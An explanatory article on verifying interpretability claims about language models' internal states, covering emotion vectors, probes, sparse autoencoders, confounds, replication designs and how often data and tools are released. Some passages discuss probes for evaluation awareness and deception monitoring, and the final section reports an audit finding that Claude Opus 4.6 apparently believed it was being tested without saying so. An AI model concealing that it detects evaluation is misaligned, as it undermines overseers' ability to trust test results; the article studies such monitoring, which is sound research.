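# Can interpretability findings built on unreleased training data be independently verified?

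## What data stands behind a claim about a model's internal state?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Some of its best-known results are internal-state claims. These are statements that a language model represents something or is in some state, based on the numbers inside the model and not only on the text it produces. Researchers have made such claims about whether a model represents a sentence as true or a situation as high-stakes, and about whether a concept such as desperation is active while it works. Developers and safety researchers would like to rely on these claims because a model's internals might reveal something that its answers leave out.

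Because no part of a model is labeled "sadness", researchers who want to find a representation of it collect texts, run the model on them, and compute a measuring tool from the resulting activations. What the tool measures therefore depends partly on the texts. If the texts stay private, outsiders who know the claim and the method may still be unable to tell whether the tool measures sadness or something that only correlated with sadness in those texts.

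### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers, its embedding. These lists, or vectors, then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how information moves through this architecture. Each layer takes its input from a running total, computes something, and adds its result back to the total. The running total is the residual stream. For one token, after L layers, it is

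h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_L

where e is the embedding and each o is the output of one layer. The vector h has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. These numbers, together with the others that the model computes inside its layers, are its activations.

A text of 200 tokens yields 200 such vectors at every layer, so researchers have to choose which to use. In *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of true and false statements, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took the vector at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) averaged the vectors from the 50th token onwards. Both methods reduce each text to one point in a high-dimensional space, and most of the tools work on sets of such points.

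### Making the tools

The simplest tool is the difference-of-means vector. Researchers take texts that have a property and texts that lack it, run the subject model (the model under study) on both groups, average the activations within each group, and subtract:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

To score a new text, researchers compute the dot product v·h by multiplying the matching entries of v and h and adding the results. They treat a high score as a sign of the property. The comparison group matters as much as the positive one. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all their emotions, so their "sad" vector represents sadness relative to emotion in general rather than to a flat, factual text.

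A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. The usual version is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as a probability. The weights w and the offset b start at arbitrary values, and a fitting procedure adjusts them to reduce the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the rest. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, followed the standard routine on 113 datasets. They ran the model on every prompt, kept one layer's activation at the last token, fitted the probe, chose its settings by cross-validation, and scored it on at least 100 texts not used in the fitting. They measured performance by AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that the probe ranks a random positive text above a random negative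 one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no property in advance. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Google DeepMind (2025) released a set of them, Gemma Scope 2, for its Gemma models in December 2025, and the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes the usual pair of functions, an encoder and a decoder:

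f = g(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function g sets most entries of f to zero. Training adjusts the matrices so that ĥ comes close to h while few entries of f are active, for instance by minimising ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the number of active entries. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, which researchers call a feature or a latent. The training text is unlabelled and often runs to billions of tokens. Researchers add labels after training. They either look at the passages on which a feature is most active and name it or, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, pass texts from two labelled groups through the encoder and pick the features whose average activity differs most between the groups.

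All of this is correlational. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal link to the model's output. Steering is the usual follow-up. Researchers add a vector to the activations while the model runs, or remove the vector's direction, and watch what happens to the behaviour:

h′ = h + αv  (adding),  h′ = h − (h·u)u  (removing, where u is v scaled to length 1)

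A steering experiment takes its vector from one of the other tools, so it depends on the data behind that tool. The steering strength α can depend on data too. Sofroniew and colleagues state strengths relative to the average size of the residual stream across a large dataset, so anyone who measures that average on other text will add a somewhat different amount of the vector at the same stated strength.

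### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations have only two entries. The first is larger for sadder texts, and the second is larger for longer ones. All the numbers here are invented.

| Texts | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, short | (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 1), (1, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Sad, short | (3, 1), (3, 2), (4, 1), (4, 2) | (3.5, 1.5) |
| Sad, long | (3, 5), (3, 6), (4, 5), (4, 6) | (3.5, 5.5) |

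With the short sad texts, the "sadness" vector is (3.5, 1.5) − (0.5, 1.5) = (3, 0), which lies exactly along the sadness axis. With the long sad texts, it is (3.5, 5.5) − (0.5, 1.5) = (3, 4), which is 53 degrees from the sadness axis and closer to the length axis. This second vector gives a long neutral text at (0.5, 5.5) a score of 23.5 and a short sad text at (3.5, 1.5) a score of 16.5, so the tool ranks the neutral text as sadder.

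The fitting data can't show that the direction mixes sadness with length. Every long sad text scores at least 29 and no short neutral text scores above 11, so the two groups look perfectly separated, and new texts generated the same way would be separated just as well. Steering wouldn't reveal the problem either. Adding (3, 4) pushes the model towards both sadness and length, so a visible change in its output would show that the vector has an effect, but not that "sadness" is the right name for it.

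A probe does no better here. Marks and Tegmark point out that when a straight line can separate the groups, unpenalised logistic regression converges to the line with the widest margin. For the long sad and short neutral texts, that puts w along (2, 3), slightly further towards length than the difference of means, (3, 4). To correct for a second feature that interferes with the first, they propose multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance within each group. This helps when the second feature varies independently of the label. In the example, length varies with the label and the spread within each group is the same in both directions, so the correction doesn't change the direction of (3, 4).

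Confound removal attacks the problem with extra data. Researchers run the model on neutral texts, find the directions along which those activations vary most (their principal components), and subtract from v whatever lies along them:

v′ = v − (v·u₁)u₁ − (v·u₂)u₂ − …

If the neutral texts differ only in length, with activations (0.5, 1), (0.5, 3), (0.5, 5) and (0.5, 7), their one principal component is (0, 1), and removing it turns (3, 4) back into (3, 0). But the result depends on the choice of neutral texts. The four in the table vary equally in both directions, so they don't identify length as the component to remove. If the "neutral" texts were all equally long but differed in gloominess, their main component would be (1, 0), and removing it would leave (0, 4), a pure length vector that would still be labeled sadness. Sofroniew and colleagues removed enough components to cover half the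 variance of their neutral texts, and they think some dataset confounds probably remain in their emotion vectors.

Real confounds can be harder to spot than length. Marks and Tegmark used statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", whose truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned them. A direction computed from these statements alone might track how probable a text is, and match truth only because the two are correlated. For the negated versions, with "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, so fitting on both kinds of statement separates truth from probability. Readers can check this because the datasets and code are public.

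### The kinds of data, and what "unreleased" means for each

Behind a single reading there can be five bodies of data, and a developer can withhold any of them separately.

| Data | Tools that need it | What "unreleased" can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, from which the subject model itself learned | None directly, though it shapes the activations that all of them use | Never published, even for some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download |
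| Fitting data, from which researchers compute the tool | All; steering takes it over with its vector | For SAEs, a description of the text mix without the exact texts or filters; for generated texts, the prompts without the results |
| Labels | Probes and difference-of-means vectors; SAEs once somebody names or selects a feature | Public texts with private labels, or a named labelling model without its instructions |
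| Neutral texts for confound removal | Any vector that researchers clean in this way | A description or a prompt, but no texts |
| Validation data, for testing the fitted tool | All | A named public corpus without the passages chosen from it, or a few printed examples |

Training data can be unreleased to different degrees. In some cases, nobody outside has seen the data or a usable account of it. A description is better, but it can leave out a detail that matters. Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for the Qwen models, has public weights, and its makers report that they filtered out unusually large activations. They don't give the cut-off, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), so that paper tries 5, 10 and 20 times the median size. Outsiders can use these SAEs but can't prepare the data in exactly the same way.

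Publishing the prompts goes further, since outsiders can then generate texts of the same kind. Sofroniew and colleagues print their prompts, their 100 story topics, and five sample stories for each of twelve emotions. A new run will still produce different stories, and if the model that wrote the originals has changed or gone offline, the differences may not be due to chance alone. Data "available on request" could be complete, but outsiders can get it only if the holder can still be reached and agrees to share it.

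Validation data deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A held-out test set can reveal that a tool has memorised its fitting texts. But if both sets were produced the same way, the test cannot reveal a confound they share, as in the two-dimensional example. Sharkey and colleagues therefore ask for tests on data from outside the fitting distribution, varied along the dimensions that matter for the task. An outsider needs to see both the fitting data and the test data to judge whether a test meets that standard.

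### Why a model so often writes the texts

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) describes the data used to fit probes that monitor deployed models as "almost always synthetic". Labeled real conversations are scarcest for what researchers most want to detect, so they have a language model generate conversations instead. Checkervarty's prompt contains a one-line task, a paragraph defining the class, one hand-written contrasting pair and a request for a batch of varied conversations. The model keeps generating until each class has 300 conversations.

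Model-written texts are cheap. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) paid less than $0.00006 for each one in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for methods of detecting and steering concepts, so ten thousand would cost under 60 cents. The texts also come with labels, because a researcher who asks for a sad story can label the result "sad". Models can label test data too, as GPT-4o did for Checkervarty's high-stakes test sets. Researchers can also control the content. Wu and colleagues had a model write hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the positive examples but lack the concept. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* describes a dataset whose input texts contain no emotion words, so differences in activation should come from the model's handling of emotion and not from the vocabulary. Length, topic and prose style still need separate controls.

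The tool may learn how one model writes about a state. Wu and colleagues acknowledge statistical biases in model-generated data, and the printed samples from the emotion study show what such a bias might look like. The model that wrote them was prompted to convey the emotion through actions and physical sensations without naming it. In two of the five "nervous" stories a character wipes their palms on their jeans, and in one of the "desperate" stories a man wipes his sweating hands on his jeans. An average over the 1,200 stories written for "nervous" may well contain some general concept of nervousness, but it may also contain traces of recurring details like this one.

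Sofroniew and colleagues see an advantage in having the subject model write its own fitting data, since the stories reflect what the model itself associates with each emotion. That is a fair point for a claim about the model's own concepts. But it creates a further problem, because the model also assigns a high likelihood to these texts, and Marks and Tegmark had to separate likelihood from truth. Validation texts from human authors are a natural check, since a test set from the same generator would share the patterns of the fitting data. The emotion study did run its vectors over public text collections.

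## What would count as verifying such a claim?

Whether a test on public text is enough depends on what the researchers claim. "The model represents desperation" may be a presence claim, that this particular model has an internal direction for desperation, or a generality claim, that language models in general form such a direction. A developer who wants to monitor the model relies on a detection claim, that a high score picks out the right episodes in actual use. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

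### Presence, generality and detection

Interpretability researchers study particular models but usually want conclusions about models in general, as Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Trott tested an easy case using Pythia, a family of small open models. Four of the Pythia sizes come in nine versions each, trained on the same data from different random seeds. Trott looked for attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that attend to the previous token. These heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps at every size, but their position in the network varied much more. Two models can therefore have components with the same function and timing in different locations, so anyone who claims that a finding generalizes has to specify which properties should match across models.

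The same is true of vectors. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares emotion vectors from two models that process both images and text. The two models' raw vectors were nearly perpendicular, but a mapping between the models, learned from five emotions, predicted the sixth with an average cosine similarity of 0.31, compared with about zero for random controls. This means the emotions were related to one another in similar ways in both models, even though the directions themselves differed. So even strong evidence that a finding generalizes across models wouldn't give an outsider the sadness direction in a closed model, or show that the developer had found the right one.

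General findings also have exceptions. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared the pattern of similarities among 21 emotions across twelve models from six families. The patterns correlated at 0.74 to 0.92 between five of the families, but the base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated with every other model at only about 0.20. Jeong thinks the comparison is unreliable for this model, whose activations nearly all point the same way, so it's hard to say whether the model lacks the shared geometry or the measure can't detect it.

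The presence of an emotion vector in a model also doesn't guarantee that it will detect the emotion. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated part of the emotion study on Google's Gemma 2 27B and found a similar arrangement of emotions. Hollowell then used the 171 vectors to score 47,274 public documents. For 90 of the vectors, the highest-scoring token in the whole collection was a numeral, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word. Among 148 high-scoring documents that contained the emotion's name, that name was the highest-scoring token in 9. The surrounding passages usually fit the emotion, though a combustion-engine patent ranked near the top for "desperate". Such vectors might work for a monitor that flags passages, but would not work for one that acts on single tokens.

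A tool can also pass a detection test without reading the state it is meant to detect. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for evaluation awareness, a model's internal sense that it is being tested. In the usual test set, the "testing" items are multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" items are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to any model's activations, separated the two with an AUC of 0.993. A probe could therefore score highly on this test set by tracking question format. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the general problem as a mismatch between the quantity researchers measure and the one their claim is about.

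Detection claims also depend on how rare the state is. Suppose a state occurs in one conversation in 1,000, and a tool detects 90% of those cases but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over a million conversations, it flags 900 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about 8% of its alarms are right. An outsider could measure that percentage without seeing the fitting data, given the finished tool, fresh conversations and a trustworthy way to label them. Labels may be the hardest of these to get for a state like an intention to deceive.

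### Five ways to check a presence claim

The terminology is inconsistent. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting them from new data. Drummond's *Replicability is not Reproducibility* (2009) roughly reverses these meanings. More specific names avoid the confusion. The table orders five checks by how closely they bear on the original finding about one model, so a failure near the top leaves fewer possible explanations than one near the bottom.

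| Check | What outsiders need | What success would show | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation: the same analysis on the same model and data | Weights, data, code and settings | The reported numbers follow from the materials | An error in the work or a step missing from the account |
| Reanalysis of the original activations | Stored activations, or scores computed from them, with labels | The conclusion survives other statistical choices | The conclusion hung on one of those choices |
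| Reconstruction on the same model | Access to the model's activations, plus the prompts and a full account of the method | The result doesn't depend on one batch of texts | A problem with the old texts, the new texts or the implementation, or bad luck |
| Cross-model replication | An open-weight model and an account of the method | Another model has a similar representation | Any of the above, or a real difference between the models |
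| Agreement with a different method | A second tool that rests on other assumptions, ideally on the same model | An artefact of one tool is less likely | Possibly only that the tools measure different things |

Recomputing published results can be difficult even when materials are released. To recompute published evaluation-awareness scores from released materials, Noël first had to work out three conventions that the publication left unstated: which tokens to drop, how to encode line breaks, and whether to shorten long prompts. After that, the scores for three of the four models matched to within 0.002. For closed models, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, notes that readers can examine the methods and observations in developers' reports but have little scope to repeat them. Even when code runs without errors, its results may not support the written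 conclusions. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates research done by AI agents, therefore has an agent repeat the experiments in a fresh session without seeing the original report, so that it can't copy the conclusions.

Reanalysis doesn't require running the model again, and the texts can stay private as long as the labels are released with the activations. Noël used released scores to re-examine a finding by Chaudhary and colleagues that evaluation awareness rises with model size across 15 models. Researchers in this area typically report the best score over all layers, which inflates the result, so Noël subtracted the inflation that selection alone would produce. The correlation with size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. A claim by Manek about which layer scores highest held up less well. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer typically varied across 26% of the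 network's depth, and in one case across 83%. A stronger check on the finding about size would have required the original contrast texts and new runs of all 15 models, so it has not been done.

Incomplete descriptions do the most damage when someone attempts a reconstruction. Noël wrote 12 versions of one published pipeline, each consistent with its description, and found that the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single factor. Jeong varied eight implementation choices within one general method, including the number of prompts, the layer and the token position, and the correlation between the resulting emotion geometries fell to about 0.02 to 0.03. When results can vary this much with choices like these, a failed reconstruction is weak evidence against the original finding, but a successful one is more informative. *Epistemic Functions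 of Replicability in Experimental Sciences*, a philosophical defence of replication, argues that a successful close repetition makes it very unlikely that the first result was a statistical accident. However, such a repetition doesn't remove a confound that the prompt or the story-writing model introduces into every batch of texts.

A cross-model replication can succeed in part, which is harder to interpret than a clean failure. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) retests a finding about how a language model plans rhymes, using open models. The original did not report steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so the replication team had to guess them. They reproduced the shape of the curve that showed where steering changes the rhyme, but not the features at the line break that were supposed to explain it. The team notes that reproducing the curve is not the same as reproducing the circuit,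 so the result counts as a replication of the behaviour but not of the representation.

Munafò and Davey Smith make the case for using different methods in a *Nature* article on triangulation, which the European Association of Science Editors summarises in *B – Triangulation* (2018). If the methods have unrelated weaknesses, a result they agree on is less likely to be an artefact. Using different methods comes last in the table because it doesn't check the reported vector or numbers. Agreement between a probe and a sparse autoencoder on the same model could still be good evidence that the model represents something of the kind. But if both tools were fitted on the same stories, their weaknesses would be related.

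### Why two studies can't explain the gap between them

Suppose study A reports some number for a closed model, say the correlation between its emotion vectors and human ratings of pleasantness. Study B rebuilds the texts, writes new code and gets a different number for an open model. If the effects simply add up, the gap is

y_A − y_B = (m_A − m_B) + (d_A − d_B) + (c_A − c_B) + (ε_A − ε_B)

where m is the effect of the model, d that of the data, c that of the implementation and ε is sampling error. This is one equation with four unknowns. If study A reports 0.80 and study B reports 0.50, both of these invented splits fit equally well:

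| | Model | Data | Implementation | Sampling error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model matters | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| The model doesn't matter | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

More texts of the same kind would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't separate the other effects, such as those of the model and the data. Agreement is ambiguous too, since a model effect of +0.20 and a data effect of −0.20 would add up to no gap. Hollowell states that, with one set of stories on each side, the differences from the original emotion study can't be divided between the model and the reconstruction, and that the main ones are small enough to be sampling error. Jeong found that a single correlation between two earlier experiments overstated the agreement for one model and understated it for another, so there is no standard direction in which to correct.

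A crossed design solves much of this. Researchers run both models on both datasets with the same code, which cancels the implementation term. The score of model i on dataset j is then

y_ij = μ + m_i + d_j + (md)_ij + ε_ij

where μ is the overall average and (md)_ij is an interaction, the extra effect of a particular model meeting a particular dataset. With study A's code and no sampling error, the two splits now give different results, and a third possibility becomes visible:

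| | Model A, data A | Model A, data B | Model B, data A | Model B, data B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model matters | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The model doesn't matter | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Model A does well only on its own data | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model effect is the average difference between the models on the same data, ½[(y_AA − y_BA) + (y_AB − y_BB)], where the first letter of each subscript is the model and the second is the data. It is 0.30 in the top row and 0 in the middle row. The data effect, ½[(y_AA − y_AB) + (y_BA − y_BB)], is 0 in the top row and 0.20 in the middle row. The implementation effect is the difference between the last score in the middle row, 0.60, and the published 0.50 that study B's code would have produced. The bottom row has an interaction, y_AA − y_AB − y_BA + y_BB, of 0.30. An interaction could easily occur when a model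 writes its own fitting data, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the emotion study.

Real scores have sampling error, which can't be distinguished from an interaction when each cell has only one score. The simplest crossed model in *Universal inference for variance components* (2025), a statistics paper, is Y_ij = U_1i + U_2j + E_ij, where U_1i is the row effect, U_2j is the column effect, and E_ij would include both sampling error and any interaction. Separating those two requires several batches of texts per dataset. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, gives two warnings that also apply here. Repeated runs with one prompt and one model support conclusions about that pair only. A reworded prompt that changes what the rater should measure is a different instrument, so crossing two "sadness" datasets helps only if both are about sadness.

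Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, crossed two models with two sets of stories and could trace a weak result to the stories. Noël crossed models with 36 pairs of prompt wordings and with sets of test items, and calculated how reliably such a design ranks the models:

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw and σ²_mi reflect how much the models' ranking changes with the wording and the item set, σ²_res is the remaining variance, and k and n are the numbers of wordings and item sets. A perfectly reliable ranking scores 1, and 0.80 is a conventional minimum. One wording and one item set gave 0.018. Unlimited items would raise that only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. These estimates come from four models in one family, so the exact values are uncertain, but two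 other families showed the same pattern.

When a model is closed and its data is unpublished, the developer has tested its own model on its own texts, but outsiders can only test a different model on different texts. Publishing the texts would be useful even if the weights stayed closed, because anyone could then run an open model on them. Those three results would be enough to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data, provided they all come from the same code and the effect of the data is the same for both models. The fourth combination, the closed model on outsiders' texts, requires the developer's cooperation.

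### Rerunning the files or starting afresh

Drummond argues that rerunning somebody's files is worth little. His example is the speed of light. In 1676 Rømer inferred that it was finite from the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io, but many astronomers preferred explanations involving Jupiter and its moons. More than fifty years later Bradley got the same answer from the apparent movement of stars, which convinced nearly everyone. Repeating Rømer's observations wouldn't have helped, because the rival explanations predicted the same timings. Drummond concludes that a second experiment is more powerful the more it differs from the first, and that an exact rerun is the weakest kind of confirmation.

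This applies to internal-state claims. Recomputing the "sadness" vector from the worked example, which partly measured length, would return exactly the same vector if the texts were the same. The National Academies note that repeated measurements can be very precise and may still only share a consistent bias. A team that collects its own human-written texts, matched for length, is unlikely to repeat the mistake. If it still finds the same structure, length is no longer a good explanation. In *Mechanist* (2026), an extreme case of independent testing, AI systems received the claims of 16 recent interpretability papers without the papers or their code, and had to design their own tests.

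Drummond is right about generality claims. They cover many models and many kinds of text, so they need varied evidence, and a perfect rerun on one model would add very little. Anyone verifying such a claim still has to check how much the evidence varies. Hollowell treats agreement with the original emotion study as convergent evidence, but used that study's prompt and its story-writing model, Claude. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the subject model, but it also means that any pattern in how Claude writes about fear could have shaped both sets of vectors. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), a follow-up from the same project, applies the unchanged pipeline to Gemma models of several sizes. This makes the models easier to compare with one another but doesn't make the texts more independent.

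The argument fails for a claim about one closed model. Suppose a developer reports that its newest model's representation of being tested stayed inactive during a safety evaluation. Even if a dozen open models had such a representation, outsiders would still not know what the developer's vector measured in that model. The original files matter here for reasons unrelated to whether a finding generalizes. Drummond suspected that sharing them would do little more than police fraud, but they also expose ordinary problems. Two of the score files that Noël examined store layers and test items the other way round from the rest, and whether a published relationship between score and model size is positive or negative depends on which orientation the researchers intended. Noël alleges no misconduct and doesn't say which is correct. An independent experiment with a different result would have added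 to the disagreement without exposing this ambiguity in the files.

Null results are the other exception, because a critic who finds nothing needs the original materials to show that the original finding is at fault. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim. A study on a different model with different texts often doesn't meet that definition for a presence claim, because people will accept agreement as support but attribute disagreement to the model, the texts or the code.

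The problem is just as bad when the developer reports the null result. A tool that can't detect deception will find none even when it is present, so agreement among several such tools isn't evidence that it is absent. An outsider could take "we found no sign of deception" as evidence only after seeing the same tool detect known cases of deception in the same model.

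## How many findings rest on data that outsiders cannot obtain?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many interpretability papers release the data, code and fitted tools that outsiders need to rerun a developer's analysis. The field also has no standardized system for auditing experiments, as Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*.

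### The nearest thing to a census

*The Story is Not the Science* covers 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. An automated evaluator ran the code for each one and worked through a checklist, and more than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. This standard was strict, because a failure in any of the evaluator's three passes counted. Many failures came from missing packages or mismatched array shapes, which a patient user could fix.

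The more serious failures involve data, including missing files that the main results depended on and missing criteria for how the researchers had selected their examples. One AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 where the rerun gave 0.72, because the agent had used only a subset of the examples. The sample included only work that came with code, since the evaluator needed something to run, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how many papers come without code.

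*Position* (2026), a paper on verifiability in the neighbouring fields of computer vision and machine learning, reports code releases for eight sets of accepted conference papers. The share of papers with training or test code available ranged from 39% to 48% across the sets. In the largest set, a language model found code links in 1,962 of the 2,872 papers, but only 1,267 had training or test code.

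Researchers seem to release data much less often than code. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (2026) examines 2,214 papers on compact or adapted open language models. About a third showed no sign of a release, and nearly as many had only a stated or incomplete one. Code or a recipe was available for 24.3%, model weights for 6.8%, and data or evaluation material for fewer than 0.2%. The remaining 4.5% provided several kinds of material or a full recipe. Even if all of that last group included data, fewer than 5% of the papers would have public data. Interpretability researchers could well release data more often, because the texts used to train a probe take up far less space than the data used to train a language model.

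Papers that give the same yes-or-no answer about release can also differ in how much they release. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) both answer yes to the question about open data and code on the checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* comes with code, results for each SAE and the newly trained SAEs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* comes with code for its results on the small model Pythia-160M but without its SAEs for the larger Apertus-8B, because linking to them would have broken the anonymity of peer review.

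### Seven works, six items

The table below therefore records six items separately for seven works from 2026. Three come from Anthropic, and their main results concern closed Claude models. The first is the emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues. In the second, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which one copy of a model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. In the third, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) computed a "Jacobian lens", which turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce, now or later in the text.

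The other four works come from universities and research institutes and use open-weight models. Van der Ben and colleagues computed emotion vectors, as did Jeong. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) fitted probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models to test whether the models' numerical ratings of their own states match their activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with ones that had some parts fixed at or near random values.

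Seven selected works can't show how often findings across the field rest on data that outsiders cannot obtain. Four of them study emotions or similar states, and none comes from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research or Goodfire, whose release practices may differ. "None found" means only that the search found no release statement, and the material may still be public.

| Work | Subject model | Fitting texts | Generation prompts | Labels or validation data | Code | Fitted tool |
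|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Closed | 60 sample stories | Printed | Public corpora named, some test prompts printed | Not released | None found |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Closed | Text mix described | Printed | Grading prompt printed | Public | Open models only |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Closed | Type of text described | Not applicable | Public | Public | Open models only |
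| Van der Ben and colleagues | Open weights | Public | Similar to the emotion study's | Public human ratings | Public | None found |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Open weights | Public corpus | Not applicable | Public benchmarks | Promised | Promised |
| Martorell and Bianchi | Open weights | Described | Described | Described | None found | None found |
| Jeong | Open weights | File named | Unclear | None found | Scripts named | None found |
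| **Public in full** | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The count for prompts covers only the four works in which a model is known to have written fitting material. The fitted tool has the lowest count because both of Anthropic's tool releases are for open models, not the Claude models behind the main results.

A missing tool matters more when remaking it takes more computing power. Van der Ben and colleagues' vectors are averages over a few thousand short stories, so anyone with their texts, their code and the two models can recompute them with little computing power. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours on one A100 processor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 16 of the faster H100 processors for a day and a half, or 576 processor-hours, for just the final stage of training an NLA on the open model Gemma-3-27B. Few outsiders would repeat that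 work just to check it, even with public code.

### Who wrote the fitting data

In three of the seven works (43%), the models under study wrote the texts used for fitting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories for the emotion study. Van der Ben and colleagues had each of their two models write a set of texts. Martorell and Bianchi had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite instructions, such as to adopt a happy or a sad persona, and computed the probes from the two sets of answers.

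The NLA study would raise the count to four. Its texts are mostly ordinary documents, but a model wrote the descriptions that the tool first learned to imitate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave passages to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for the features that a language model reading them would use to predict the next words. The prompt told Claude to focus on what that model "must be 'thinking about'" where the passage ends. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The style of Claude's summaries also persisted through later training. If the researchers had not printed the prompt, readers could not see that when an NLA's output reads like a train of thought, the format comes partly from a prompt that asked for one.

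Korznikov and colleagues used web pages, and Gurnee and colleagues used text resembling pretraining data. Jeong's short passages come from a file that accompanies the project, and it is unclear who or what wrote them.

### Prompts without texts

The emotion study is the clearest case of a paper that published its prompts but not its full set of texts. The full set has 205,200 stories, 1,200 for each of 171 emotions. The paper prints 60 of them, or one in 3,420, and 159 of the emotions have no printed example. The researchers checked the content by reading ten stories for each of 30 emotions, or 300 in total.

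Outsiders can judge the prompts, which are good in some respects. The researchers told the model to avoid the emotion's name and direct synonyms, and to mix first-person and third-person narration. But the prompts show only what the researchers asked for. The list of emotions includes "afraid", "frightened", "scared" and "terrified", for example, and outsiders would need the stories to check whether the model wrote about these differently. If it didn't, the four vectors would differ mostly by chance. To remove confounds, the researchers also used neutral dialogues. They asked for dialogues with no emotion at all, including examples involving code, facts, work and practical tasks. Outsiders would need the dialogues themselves to check whether the model followed these instructions and what proportion of the dialogues were of each kind.

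The missing stories would be technically easy to publish, since they are short paragraphs of fiction and not user conversations. The code is also missing, so van der Ben and colleagues had to rebuild the method from its description. They list this as a possible reason why their numbers differ from the originals.

### Public tools for open models, main results on closed ones

The other two Anthropic works come with much more material. The NLA study has training code, and the Hugging Face user kitft has published a collection, *NLA Models*, with versions for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The Jacobian lens has an open-source implementation, along with the raw prompts for the experiments in the main text. A Hugging Face page, *jacobian lens*, offers pre-fitted lenses for download. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, hosts interactive versions of both tools.

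These releases let outsiders test the methods, but not what the researchers found in Claude. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Outsiders can't apply the public NLAs to Opus 4.6, because an NLA works only on the activations of the model it was trained for and perhaps those of close variants.

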